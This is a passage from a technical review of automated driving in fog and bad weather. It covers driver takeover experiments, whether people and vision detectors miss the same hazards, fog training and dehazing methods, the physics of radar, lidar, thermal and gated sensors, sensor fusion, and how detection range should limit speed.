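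Some takeover experiments do not test the effects of weather. *Ozone* (2026) used the same daytime weather in every scenario so that weather would not distort the comparison, and *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) lists rain, snow and fog as conditions for future tests. *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, by Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), tested all three in a simulator at Newcastle University. The study recruited 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81.

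Each person read aloud from a tablet while the car drove itself at 30 or 60 mph (48 or 97 km/h). After a minute the system detected a stationary car in the lane and used a red message and a recorded voice to ask the driver to take over. The driver had 20 seconds to reach the other lane if the car's speed didn't change. Everyone did this once in each kind of weather, in random order.

The researchers counted collisions, including running off the road, together with critical encounters, in which the driver left the lane with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. There were two such events in 152 runs in clear weather or rain, 23 in 76 runs in snow, and 50 in 76 runs in fog. The paper doesn't report the two types of event separately.

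Drivers were hardly slower to take the controls. On average they had their eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 2.5 seconds in clear weather and 2.7 seconds in fog. Weather had no clear overall effect on the time until they first steered or pressed a pedal. They did, however, signal their lane change much later. The table gives the averages at 60 mph, along with a calculation of when the stationary car would have come into view at that speed:

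| Weather | Visibility | Stationary car comes into view | Driver signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | about 1,000 m | at once | after 8.8 s |
| Rain | about 400 m | after 5 s | after 12.3 s |
| Snow | about 200 m | after 13 s | after 18.6 s |
| Fog | about 100 m | after 16 s | after 21.0 s |

Most of the delay in fog and snow was probably time spent waiting to see the obstacle. The takeover request didn't include a reason, so in fog drivers could hold the wheel for more than ten seconds without knowing what was ahead. The average of 21 seconds is longer than the 20 seconds the car would have taken to reach the obstacle at full speed, which means many drivers must have slowed down.

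Age made a difference mainly in snow, where older drivers had 17 collisions or critical encounters and younger drivers had six. In fog, older drivers had 26 and younger drivers 24. When the obstacle appears only 100 m ahead, quick reactions evidently do not help enough.

The experiment tested an impaired driver with an unimpaired system. In fog with 100 m visibility, the simulated car detected the obstacle from 536 m away, which no camera could do in that fog. A camera that detected it only at 100 m could give at most 3.7 seconds' warning at 60 mph. Drivers in the foggy runs took 4.3 seconds on average to first steer or use a pedal. Some would react faster to a more urgent request, but the average driver would have almost no time left to steer or brake.

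Li and colleagues also kept the car's speed the same in all weather and could not simulate a slippery road. A real car might slow down in fog, which would make the task easier, but a wet road would make it harder. At 60 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds to an obstacle 100 m ahead can barely stop in time on a dry road, but needs about 112 m on a wet one. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so the results can't separate the danger of automation from the danger of driving at that speed in fog.

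### A takeover that fog did not affect

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) found no such effect. In a simulator, 30 people watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h, two, three or four seconds behind. When the takeover request came, the car ahead kept its speed, began to brake gently or began to brake hard. Each person drove all 18 combinations, half in clear air and half in fog with 140 m visibility.

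The drivers pressed the takeover button after 3.1 seconds in clear air and 3.2 seconds in fog. They then took 4.1 seconds in clear air and 3.7 seconds in fog to first steer or use a pedal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fog also had no significant effect on the type of response or the risk of a collision. The length of the gap mattered much more. When the car ahead braked, the odds of coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision were about 80% lower with a four-second gap than with a two-second gap.

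Peng and colleagues explain the result by how close the car ahead was. Even at the longest gap it was about 89 m away, well within the 140 m visibility, and drivers could see its tail lamps. They also note that earlier studies of takeover in fog had conflicting results. Their result is compatible with the Newcastle experiment if fog matters mainly when it hides the hazard, because drivers could then manage a slowing car within view but not a stationary car beyond the visibility range.

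Fog may still have affected how people judged the gap. With gentle braking and the two longer gaps, more drivers pressed the accelerator first in fog than in clear air, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that these drivers misjudged the distance.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeover. In one collection of 520 cases from the literature, mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically took much longer than the average. Times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

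Liang and colleagues conclude that takeover results improve when drivers have more warning time than they need, but get worse when that time is unnecessarily long, partly because an early request can seem like a false alarm. Fog could make this worse, since a driver who takes over and sees only grey for 15 seconds may decide that nothing is there. This is an inference, because the Newcastle experiment did not record what drivers thought about the request.

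### Do drivers rely on the system too much in fog?

Whether relying on the system cancels its benefit depends on how closely drivers watch the road in fog while it is on. The car-following study by Saffarian and colleagues offers some evidence, because the same people steered behind another car in fog with and without automatic control of the gap.

In fog, people felt about as much risk with automatic control as when they used the pedals themselves. At a gap of about 26 m, they rated their feeling of risk at 28% with automation and 34% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected lower ratings with automation because it took over most of the work. In an earlier pilot experiment in which the car ahead drove less steadily, people did report less risk with automatic following.

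Their steering, however, suggests that they put in less effort. In the part of the test where the speed of the car ahead varied, the average gap in fog was about 30 m both with and without automation. With automatic control, people moved the wheel about a quarter less, and their position in the lane typically varied by 34 cm, compared with 27 cm without it. The extra 7 cm put nobody in danger in a lane 5 m wide, but the result shows that drivers can feel the same risk and still control the car less closely.

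The study can't show whether drivers would have stepped in to prevent a collision, because no hazard appeared and the automatic control never failed. The first participant pressed the brake repeatedly during automatic following in fog, which interfered with the system, so the researchers told all later participants not to brake in the automated sessions.

Siebert and Wallis (2019) studied how comfortable people are with different following distances in a highly automated car. Drivers followed a car in clear air, the same car in fog, and a truck that blocked their view of the lane ahead, and they rated their comfort with a lever. They generally needed a larger gap to feel comfortable when they could see less, even though the car was highly automated. People who drive themselves in fog tend to follow more closely, perhaps because they need the car ahead to guide their steering.

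Drivers may also trust a system in fog because it has been reliable in clear weather. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a simulator experiment, linked reliable in-car assistants to more trusting behaviour. In the worked example, the system handles about 93% of hazards over the year but only 60% in fog. With 20 hazards a year, the driver would meet one in fog, too few to learn the difference from experience.

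Drivers can see fog, though, and may take it as a warning. For *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), researchers made videos of automated cars that either coped with a problem or failed. In one failure, the car did not detect a broken-down truck in fog and hit it. Bad weather might have let viewers predict the failures, so the researchers also added it to three videos in which the car coped.

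Partial automation can do harm even when the driver stays alert. Drivers tend to slow down a little in fog, but a system that holds the speed set in clear weather removes that small protection unless the driver lowers the setting.

### Do people and detectors miss the same things?

The joint-failure argument is weaker if people and neural networks see differently enough to miss different hazards, because each can then still cover for the other, even in fog. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which people and networks name the objects in the same degraded photographs.

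*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) reports that people coped better than networks with reduced contrast and added noise. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation and found people more robust to nearly all of them. In both experiments, the errors of people and networks became less alike as the images got worse. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) reports that both people and networks failed to recognise some heavily distorted photographs, while only one of them failed on others.

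Counting shared errors is not enough to show that two observers fail alike, because two poor observers will often be wrong on the same image by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore uses a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share their accuracies would produce if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means their errors are independent, and 1 means they fail on the same images.

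In the worked example, the driver is right about 80% of hazards in fog and the system about 60%, so the expected agreement if their errors are independent is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If the system misses 60% of the hazards the driver misses, the observed agreement is 0.64 and the error consistency, κ, is about 0.18. Even this low error consistency can raise joint failures in fog by half, from 8% to 12% of hazards.

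In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted photographs by how hard people found them, then compared the errors of people and many types of network. For almost every network, people's errors were more like other people's than like the network's. On this evidence, a camera is a better backup for a driver than a second person with the same miss rate would be.

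Reduced contrast, the distortion most like fog, was a partial exception. People agreed unusually well about which low-contrast images were hard, even at very low contrast. For convolutional networks, a common design for detectors, error consistency with people fell almost to zero in strong blur and noise but fell less in low contrast. People and networks often gave different wrong answers in low contrast, which may be why the older experiments found that their errors diverged. For a braking system, this difference hardly matters if neither recognises the hazard.

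These experiments are only indirect evidence about driving. Each photograph had one main object to name, whereas a detector must also find objects in a street scene. The researchers reduced contrast evenly across the image, but fog reduces it more for objects farther away. Xu and colleagues tested only four people per condition.

Error consistency also becomes less informative as fog thickens. Xu and colleagues left out the most severe distortions, in which people could only guess, because agreement beyond chance disappears there. Those conditions are the most dangerous on the road. If the driver misses 90% of hazards and the system misses 95%, about 86% of hazards go unnoticed by both, even if their errors are independent.

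### How fog gives both the same limit

The physics of fog is another reason to expect the driver's and camera's misses to overlap. Light from a stationary car passes through almost the same fog to reach both, so they receive nearly the same contrast. By the standard fog formula, an object with contrast C in clear air can be detected up to a distance of ln(C/c)/β, where c is the minimum contrast the observer needs and β is the fog's extinction coefficient. If the camera's detector needs twice as much contrast as the driver, its maximum detection distance is shorter by ln(2)/β, or about 0.69/β.

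At 1 km visibility, this difference is about 230 m. It shrinks to 23 m in fog with 100 m visibility and to 12 m at 50 m, a distance a car covers in 0.4 seconds at 100 km/h. One observer therefore has less time to make up for the other's weaker sight as the fog thickens.

The results from the Ingolstadt fog hall fit this pattern. Most detectors lost the dummy car at a distance of about 29 to 45 m, and the researchers stopped seeing it clearly in the recordings within the same range. A car travelling at motorway speed needs far more distance than that to stop.

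At high speed, it can make no difference whether the driver or the detector detects an obstacle first. In fog with 50 m visibility, a car travelling at 100 km/h on a wet road cannot stop before hitting a dark stationary car, even if both detect it as soon as the fog allows.

The camera and the driver can both still see large, close objects. In the example images from Mahin and colleagues, the detector found fewer objects in fog but still recognised large, distinct vehicles, which a driver would also be most likely to notice. Both have difficulty seeing a small pedestrian in dark clothes.

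### When the two fail separately

Drivers miss hazards for reasons that do not affect a camera, such as looking at a phone. On a clear day, inattention is probably the main reason they miss large objects, so the driver and the system have little reason to miss the same ones. Fog also hides hazards from attentive drivers, and the camera is likely to miss many of these too. Suppose, with invented figures, that inattention causes half of the driver's misses in fog and the fog itself causes the other half. If the system misses 40% of the hazards the driver missed through inattention and 80% of those hidden by fog, it misses 60% of all the hazards the driver missed, as in the less favourable version of the worked example.

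This distinction matters for how engineers set requirements. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes that a vision system should stay accurate until a change in the image is large enough to impair people. The researchers measured that limit by having 2,000 people recognise cars in photographs with eight kinds of change, including frost and altered contrast. A system that met the requirement would be a good backup for an inattentive driver. But the requirement doesn't cover hazards that the weather also hides from people, and those are the ones an attentive driver most needs help with.

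Rain probably causes less overlap between camera and driver impairment than fog. In *Physics Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, fog reduced detection roughly in line with distance, while rain's effect was erratic. A streak or drop can hide a pedestrian from the camera but not from a driver who looks through another part of the windscreen. The table applies the same reasoning to other effects, so its entries are inferred from the physics and are not measured rates of joint failure.

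| Effect | Does it impair camera and driver together? |
|---|---|
| Fog or dense spray between the car and the hazard | Yes, both lose distant and low-contrast objects |
| Low sun or oncoming headlights | Often, since both face the same way |
| Heavy snowfall | Partly, since the veil affects both but single flakes do not |
| A drop, dirt or ice in front of the camera | Usually only the camera |
| Condensation or a film across the whole windscreen | Yes, though the driver may notice it and clear the glass |
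| A driver looking away from the road | Only the driver |

A camera blocked by ice can miss every hazard ahead while the driver sees the road well. This is dangerous mainly if the driver relies on the camera without knowing it is blocked. In dense fog, the driver sees about as poorly as the camera, even if they know exactly how poor its view is.

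## How far can better training and other sensors restore detection?

In fog, the driver and the camera lose many of the same objects because both depend on the light that gets through. Engineers can train the detector on images of bad weather, clean each image before the detector receives it, or add sensors that work differently. Training and cleaning can only use what the camera recorded, so neither can recover a pedestrian whose contrast has fallen below the camera's noise. A different kind of sensor can still detect that pedestrian if its own signal gets through the weather.

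### Training on fog

Training on foggy images removes domain shift and greatly improves detection in artificial fog. In the *FogDrive* scenes with 50 m visibility, a detector trained on clear images found 25% of the vehicles. A detector trained on the same fog found 59%, close to the 62% that the first detector found in clear air. Precision also rose from 0.69 to 0.85, so the second detector did not find more vehicles simply by outputting more boxes.

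Chaar and Weidl trained a separate detector for each of five conditions, from clear air to β = 0.12, a visibility range of about 25 m. They then tested every detector in every condition. The table gives the share of objects missed:

| Visibility range in the test | Trained on clear images | Trained on the same fog as the test | Trained on fog with 50 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | – | 69% |
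| 100 m | 72% | 66% | 68% |
| 50 m | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 33 m | 88% | 73% | 72% |
| 25 m | 92% | 77% | 76% |

Training on matching fog recovered about 70% of the lost detections at 100 m visibility and 54% at 25 m. In the densest fog, recall rose from 0.08 to 0.23 but stayed well below the 0.36 that the clear-weather detector reached in clear air.

In the densest fog, with 25 m visibility, the detector trained on that fog missed slightly more objects than those trained at 33 or 50 m. Many labelled objects are almost invisible in such images, so the network may learn to draw boxes on plain grey. The detector trained at 25 m also missed 78% of objects in clear air, compared with 64% for the one trained on clear images. Chaar and Weidl suggest that a car could carry three detectors, for clear air, light fog and moderate fog. The car would need a reliable estimate of the fog's density to choose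 between them.

Both experiments probably overstate what training can recover, because of how the software adds fog. The standard formula multiplies the whole clear image by the share of light that gets through. This weakens the objects and the noise in the original photograph equally, so their ratio stays the same. In real fog, the objects fade but the noise remains. Artificial fog destroys information only where it makes a brightness difference too small for the image's 256 brightness steps to record. When visibility is 50 m, a difference of 100 steps in clear air is still one step at 75 m, and a network can learn to use it. In a real camera, noise would usually hide a single step.

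### From artificial fog to real fog

The largest of the recent training experiments tested whether the benefit carries over to real fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* introduces Clear2Fog, software that adds fog to clear camera images and lidar scans. The researchers applied it to 270,000 daytime images from Waymo and trained a Faster R-CNN detector on clear images, on fog with 150 m visibility, or on a mixture from 50 to 300 m. The real test images are 1,140 foggy photographs from the European *Seeing Through Fog* collection. The table gives the mAP:

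| Training images | Clear test images | Artificial fog, 50 to 300 m | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.249 | 0.065 |
| Fog with 150 m visibility | 0.293 | 0.305 | 0.063 |
| Fog from 50 to 300 m | 0.308 | 0.312 | 0.059 |

Training on the mixture raised the score by a quarter in artificial fog but slightly lowered it in real fog. All three detectors have very low scores in the last column, partly because the photographs come from another continent and another camera. That difference may have hidden a small benefit, but the result does not support the idea that artificial fog alone prepares a detector for real fog.

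Training on real images helped far more. The researchers trained a detector on about 70% of the foggy photographs, roughly 800, and it scored 0.255 on the held-out test images. The detector also learned from those photographs what European roads look like through that camera, so not all of the improvement came from learning to handle fog.

Training on artificial fog first and on the real photographs afterwards helped little. At the usual learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of images changes the network, this scored 0.245 to 0.249, worse than training on real photographs alone. At ten times that rate, the Clear2Fog versions reached 0.257 and 0.261. The headline gain of 0.0117 came from an older set of artificial images, Multifog KITTI, which reached 0.267. The researchers compared learning rates on the test images, which tends to overstate the best result, and the test set contained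 only about 170 photographs. Clear2Fog's best gain over real photographs alone, 0.006, is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

Training with a mix of fog densities required fewer images. Three quarters of the set gave about the same results in artificial fog as the full set did with a single density.

There is less evidence on rain and snow. When the racing team described earlier retrained its cone detector on artificial weather, scores rose only a little in rain and fell in snow. Artificial rain usually leaves out spray, reflections and water on the windscreen, so real recordings probably matter even more for rain than for fog. But nobody can label a pedestrian who is invisible in the recording. Video partly solves this problem, because once a car emerges from the fog at 30 m, software can trace it back through the earlier frames and label it where it was still too faint to recognise.

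### Cleaning the image before detection

Restoration software tries to turn a foggy image into a clear one that an ordinary detector can handle. A well-known method from 2009, the dark channel prior, needs no training. In a clear outdoor photograph, almost every small patch contains at least one pixel that is nearly black in one of the three colours. Fog raises that darkest value towards the brightness of the airlight. If the airlight has a brightness of 200 and the darkest value in a patch is 120, the patch is about 60% airlight and t is about 0.4. The software then subtracts the airlight and scales up what remains. A white car or a snowy road has no dark pixels, so the method treats it as fog.

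Newer methods use neural networks trained on pairs of foggy and clear images. Researchers usually rate the results by PSNR, which measures in decibels how closely the restored image matches the clear original, pixel by pixel. *FogDrive* compares this rating with what a detector finds afterwards. The results below are for 50 m visibility, and only the detector in the fifth row had trained on fog:

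| Image given to the detector | PSNR | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy, untreated | 11.6 dB | 25% |
| Cleaned with the dark channel prior | 12.6 dB | 44% |
| Cleaned with DehazeFormer, a neural network | 13.2 dB | 31% |
| Cleaned with DehazeFormer, retrained on these scenes | 22.8 dB | 41% |
| Foggy, untreated, detector trained on fog | 11.6 dB | 59% |
| Clear original | – | 62% |

The retrained network produced by far the most faithful images, but the detector found slightly fewer vehicles in them than in the 2009 method's output. The older method exaggerates contrast and looks unnatural, but it strengthens the edges a detector relies on. Neither method improved detection nearly as much as training the detector on fog. Across the three fog densities, the best restoration recovered 40 to 50% of the mAP lost to fog.

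Restoring images helps detection less in real fog than in artificial fog. Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, ran one YOLO detector on foggy images from ACDC, the Swiss collection, with and without restoration. The detector's mAP on the untreated images was 37.3%. DehazeFormer, trained on other hazy images, raised it to 38.0%. A version trained on artificial fog lowered it to 35.6%, although that version had recovered almost all of the loss on artificial test images. The dark channel prior lowered it to 35.1%, and MITNet, a faster network, lowered it to 28.3%.

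ACDC's fog may be fairly thin, in which case restoration had little detail to recover and could easily damage what was already visible. The 0.7-point difference is also small and comes from a single detector. Still, the test shows that success in artificial fog does not predict success in real fog. Clear2Fog's results show the same for training.

Aryashad and colleagues also tried Flux, a general image-editing model, with written instructions to remove the fog. When the instruction was detailed, a language model rated Flux's images highest for visibility and for how easy the objects looked to detect, and 12 people largely agreed with its ratings. On artificial fog, however, the detector scored lower on Flux's images (23.8%) than on those from the DehazeFormer version trained for that fog (25.6%). Editing models can shift objects by a few pixels, which lowers the score even if the detector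 finds them. They can also add details that were never there, which is a serious fault in a system that decides when to brake.

Restoration also takes time. On an older graphics card, DehazeFormer took 1.25 seconds per large image, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 35 m. The dark channel prior took 0.3 seconds, and the image editors took more than 30 seconds. Smaller images and newer chips would shorten these times, but a camera that delivers ten frames a second leaves at most 0.1 seconds for each image.

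Some tests are more favourable. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) first estimates how dense the haze is and then chooses a light, moderate or complex treatment. This is sensible because strong processing can damage images with only thin fog. The paper reports gains of up to 13 points of mAP on real foggy photographs, but that is a best case, and the benefit also depends on how poorly the detector performs without dehazing.

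In drone images, *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* found that restoration helped mainly when the detector had not trained on fog. It suggests that restoration can leave halos and distorted edges, which matter most for small, distant objects. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of work on aerial images, found that the effect of restoration on detection varied by method, and that the differences shrank once the detector had adapted to restored images. Both results agree with those from *FogDrive*, although drone and car cameras capture very different scenes.

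Rain should be easier to remove than fog. A streak usually hides a given pixel for only one frame, so the frames before and after show what was behind it. *FluidRain* (2026) uses three frames and recovered 25% of the detection performance lost to rain on the KITTI driving images. *RainDancer* (2026) adds an event camera, a sensor in which each pixel reports changes in brightness as they happen. On a general video collection with added rain, detectors did about as well on its restored frames as on the clean originals, but it was trained on the same collection, which makes the task easier. Another method scored slightly higher in detection even though its images were less faithful to the originals. These methods don't help with a drop that stays on the lens, because it can hide the same part of the scene for many frames.

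### Why wavelength matters

A sensor's ability to get through weather depends largely on how the particles compare in size with the wavelength it uses. A useful measure is the particle's circumference divided by the wavelength, x = πD/λ, where D is the diameter. If x is much larger than 1, the particle scatters about the same amount of light at every wavelength. If x is far below 1, scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength and becomes negligible. The table gives x for a fog droplet of 10 micrometres and a raindrop of 2 mm:

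| Sensor | Typical wavelength | Fog droplet | Raindrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.55 micrometres | 57 | 11,000 |
| Lidar or gated camera | 0.9 micrometres | 35 | 7,000 |
| Thermal camera | 10 micrometres | 3 | 600 |
| Radar at 77 GHz | 4 mm | 0.008 | 1.6 |

Fog looks white or grey because its droplets scatter all visible colours about equally. They scatter a lidar's near-infrared light almost as much, because its wavelength is only slightly longer. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* simulates this scattering by sampling droplets of many sizes and multiplying the light each one removes by the number of droplets in the air, which gives the fog's β for the lidar beam.

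Radar waves are at least a hundred times longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and weaken the signal more. By a standard engineering formula, rain of 25 mm per hour removes roughly 40% of a signal's power over 100 m and back. Because the echo from a car weakens with the fourth power of distance, that loss shortens the radar's range by only a little over a tenth.

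### Radar

Radar's long wavelength lets it pass through fog but also limits how finely it can resolve direction. An antenna can separate two objects only if their directions differ by at least about the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a wavelength of 4 mm and a width of 10 cm, that is 0.04 radians, or 4 m at a distance of 100 m, compared with 5 cm for one pixel of the example camera. A typical lane is about 3.5 m wide, so radar data may not show whether a vehicle at that distance is in the car's lane or beside it.

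Radar makes up for some of this by measuring speed directly. A moving car stands out because its echo shifts in frequency by a different amount from the road's, but a stopped car is hard to pick out because it approaches at the same speed as the bridges and signs around it. Many older systems largely ignored stationary echoes, including those from stopped cars, to avoid braking for every bridge. Newer "4D" radars use many more antennas to sharpen the picture and also measure height, which helps distinguish a car from a bridge. They still provide far less detail than a camera, and people reflect radar weakly.

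### Lidar

A lidar measures distances precisely, even in darkness, by timing the return of short laser pulses. Like a headlight beam, each pulse crosses the fog twice. At 36 m in fog with 50 m visibility, only about 1.3% of the light remains after both crossings, whereas a camera still receives 12% of the contrast. In the densest *FogDrive* scenes, the simulated lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 m, which is just enough distance for an automatic system to stop from 60 km/h on a wet road.

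If fog near the sensor returns a stronger echo than the car behind it, the lidar may record a point in mid-air and miss the car. Many devices record several echoes per pulse, which helps when both echoes are strong enough to register. Snowflakes produce similar false points around the sensor. Software can delete isolated points, but a pedestrian 80 m away may also appear as only a few points, so aggressive filtering can remove the pedestrian too.

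According to *FogDrive*, so few points survive in dense fog that detection remains limited no matter how many scenes the network has trained on.

### Gated and thermal cameras

A gated camera sends out an infrared flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance arrives. To see the road between 50 and 100 m ahead, it opens about 330 nanoseconds after the flash and closes about 330 nanoseconds later. Light scattered back by fog or snow in the first 50 m arrives before the shutter opens. This removes most of the glare that fog and snow scatter back from headlights at night. However, fog still weakens the flash on its way there and back. When visibility is 100 m, only about 1% of the light remains after travelling to an object 75 m away and back. By day, the camera also records sunlight while the shutter is open.

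A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it needs no light source, and the radiation crosses the fog only once. People are usually warmer than the road, so the camera is well suited to detecting pedestrians, the hazard that ordinary cameras miss most. Thermal radiation gets through fog much better than visible light when the droplets are only 1 or 2 micrometres wide, but most of this advantage disappears in thick fog, where droplets are often 10 micrometres or more. A parked car that has cooled to the temperature of its surroundings is hard to see, and rain reduces the temperature differences between objects. Ordinary windscreen glass also blocks thermal radiation, so the camera has to be mounted outside, where snow and dirt can cover it.

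The table sums up how the sensors differ. It describes their physical limits rather than measured detection rates:

| Sensor | Main strength in bad weather | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Passes through fog, measures speed | Coarse detail, stopped objects hard to single out |
| Lidar | Precise distances, works at night | Short range and false points in dense fog and snow |
| Gated camera | Removes nearby backscatter at night | Flash crosses the fog twice, weaker by day |
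| Thermal camera | Shows warm people in the dark | Little gain in coarse fog, cold objects fade |

### What combining sensors adds

In 2020, Bijelic and colleagues published *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, the first large attempt to measure on real roads how far better training and other sensors can restore detection. *FogDrive* reports that they drove about 10,000 km with an ordinary camera, a gated camera, a thermal camera, lidar and radar, and collected about 100,000 labels, some of them in natural fog and snow. Chaar and Weidl report that Bijelic's system, which combined all of these sensors except the thermal camera, scored 76.69 in heavy fog. Without a score for the ordinary camera alone, that figure doesn't show how much the other sensors added.

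*FogDrive* allows a rough comparison by fog density:

| Sensors | 165 m visibility | 100 m | 50 m | Loss from 165 m to 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone, trained on each density | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 | 7% |
| Lidar alone | 0.916 | 0.892 | 0.758 | 17% |
| Camera and lidar | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.655 | 15% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.663 | 15% |

The scores don't show whether the camera did better or worse than the other sensor combinations, because the tasks differed. The camera's detector had to draw boxes in the image around vehicles up to 100 m away, while the others had to locate each vehicle in three dimensions but only within about 40 m. The last column is more useful, and shows that even at close range, systems with lidar lost a larger share of their score as the fog thickened than the fog-trained camera did. Lidar may therefore not be a reliable backup when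 a camera fails in dense fog.

Radar raised the score by only about 0.01 at each density, and least in the thickest fog, where it should have helped most. The test design may have affected this result. The radar faced forwards, so it covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles, the simulator did not model how strongly each object reflects radar, and the system with radar apparently trained for longer. Another camera-and-lidar network in the same work scored 0.908 in light fog, so differences in design and training mattered far more than the radar. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a real radar would perform on a foggy motorway.

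In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used K-Radar, a collection of real camera, lidar and 4D radar recordings. Snow, rain or fog hid everything from the camera in 9 of its 58 sequences and part of the view in another 28. The researchers added the camera to two existing detectors that used lidar and radar. The camera improved both in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made the results worse, because the network also used the parts of the image that snow or water had blocked.

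The proposed method estimates how reliable each part of the camera image is. During training, a network compares what the camera shows at a point with what lidar and radar measured there, using images that people had marked as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked. After training, it can estimate reliability from the image alone. The system then multiplies the camera's signal at each point by 0.2 + 0.8R, where R is the estimated reliability from 0 to 1, so a fully blocked area keeps a fifth of its influence. At best, the method improved average precision over lidar and radar alone by 6.5 points seen from above and 7.4 points in three dimensions. The tests on K-Radar covered only the detection of cars, not pedestrians.

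Park and colleagues also note that severe weather makes returns sparser for radar as well as lidar. This corrects *FogDrive*, which assumes that fog does not affect radar. That assumption is reasonable for fog droplets in the air, but not for wet snow on the radar's cover.

*SAMFusion* (2025) is the most relevant test for pedestrians. It combines an ordinary camera, a gated camera, lidar and radar, and tests detection of people 50 to 80 m away. The extra sensors made detection more reliable, especially in low light, and leaving out the gated camera made the results slightly worse at night. Lidar returns few points from a person at that distance, so the cameras supply much of the detail.

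### Should a car rely on cameras alone?

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued publicly for years that cameras are enough. He says that people drive by sight and that engineers designed roads, signs and lamps for it, so software that understands images well enough should manage too. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, he said that cameras were far more precise and that a car with both has to choose between them when their readings conflict. In 2025 he wrote that such conflicts make cars with radar and lidar less safe. Cameras are also cheap, so Tesla can fit them to every car and learn from a very large fleet.

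Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, which have different weaknesses, and its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes them as complementary, especially in bad weather. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The driving system also distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road and slows down when it detects less grip. Waymo says its cars already cope with rain, fog and freezing temperatures, and that it has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. These are the company's own claims, and the statement gives no miss rates by weather or by sensor.

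The argument from human sight is strongest on a clear day. Fog impairs sight, and a camera that only matches a good driver will lose a pedestrian in dark clothing at about the same distance as the driver would. Such a car can still be safe if it recognises how far it can see and slows down to suit, as a careful driver would. The American investigation described earlier concerns whether Tesla's system reliably recognises how far it can see.

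Musk is right that sensors can contradict each other, and the K-Radar results show that adding a sensor can do harm if its data are combined badly. How much a second sensor helps or harms depends on how readily the system acts on its detections when the camera finds nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera misses 60% of stopped cars in fog and the radar independently misses 20%. A system that brakes when either sensor detects a car misses 12%. A system that brakes only when both detect it misses 68%, more than the camera alone. Carmakers still have good reason to require both, because a system that brakes on either detection also brakes for the false alarms of both sensors.

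A disagreement between sensors can also reveal that the camera is failing. A camera-only car has to infer this from the image. Cost is a fair argument against lidar on cheap cars, though lidar prices have fallen considerably. It is a weak argument against radar, which carmakers have fitted to ordinary cars for years.

In dense fog, the case from physics for adding radar to a camera is much stronger than the case for adding lidar, because droplets scatter the light that both lidar and cameras depend on. Lidar helps more at night and in lighter weather. A direct test would switch off one sensor at a time in cars now on sale and measure how many stopped vehicles and pedestrians each car misses at a known visibility range.

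## When should the system slow down, hand over or stay off?

Even a car with several kinds of sensor will sometimes enter weather in which it can't detect an obstacle early enough to stop. It then has to slow down, involve the driver or stop driving. The best choice depends on how far ahead the system can still detect obstacles, whether the driver can see any better, and how closely other traffic is following.

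### Limits that the car can measure

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design it, including the type of road, the speed, the area, the time of day and the weather. A Level 3 system's ODD might be limited to motorways by day, at up to 95 km/h, without snow or heavy rain. Outside those limits, the maker does not claim that the system can drive safely.

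A limit such as "no heavy rain" works only if the car can recognise heavy rain. "Heavy" is also vague, and in the same rainfall a camera's view can be good or poor depending on the wipers and the spray. A limit based on detection distance is more useful. For example, the system may drive at 100 km/h only while it can detect a stationary car 91 m ahead. The car can check whether it meets such a limit using the methods described earlier for detecting degradation, though each has gaps.

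Many countries outside the United States apply *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) to partial automation. It uses the term "system boundaries" for these systems and reserves "operational design domain" (ODD) for automated driving systems, which must manage every situation that can reasonably be expected within their ODD. A partial automation system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to be in control at all times.

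### The speed that fits the detection range

A car can stop in time if its stopping distance is no longer than its detection range, R. Setting the two equal and solving the earlier formula for speed gives

v = a·(√(t² + 2R/a) − t),

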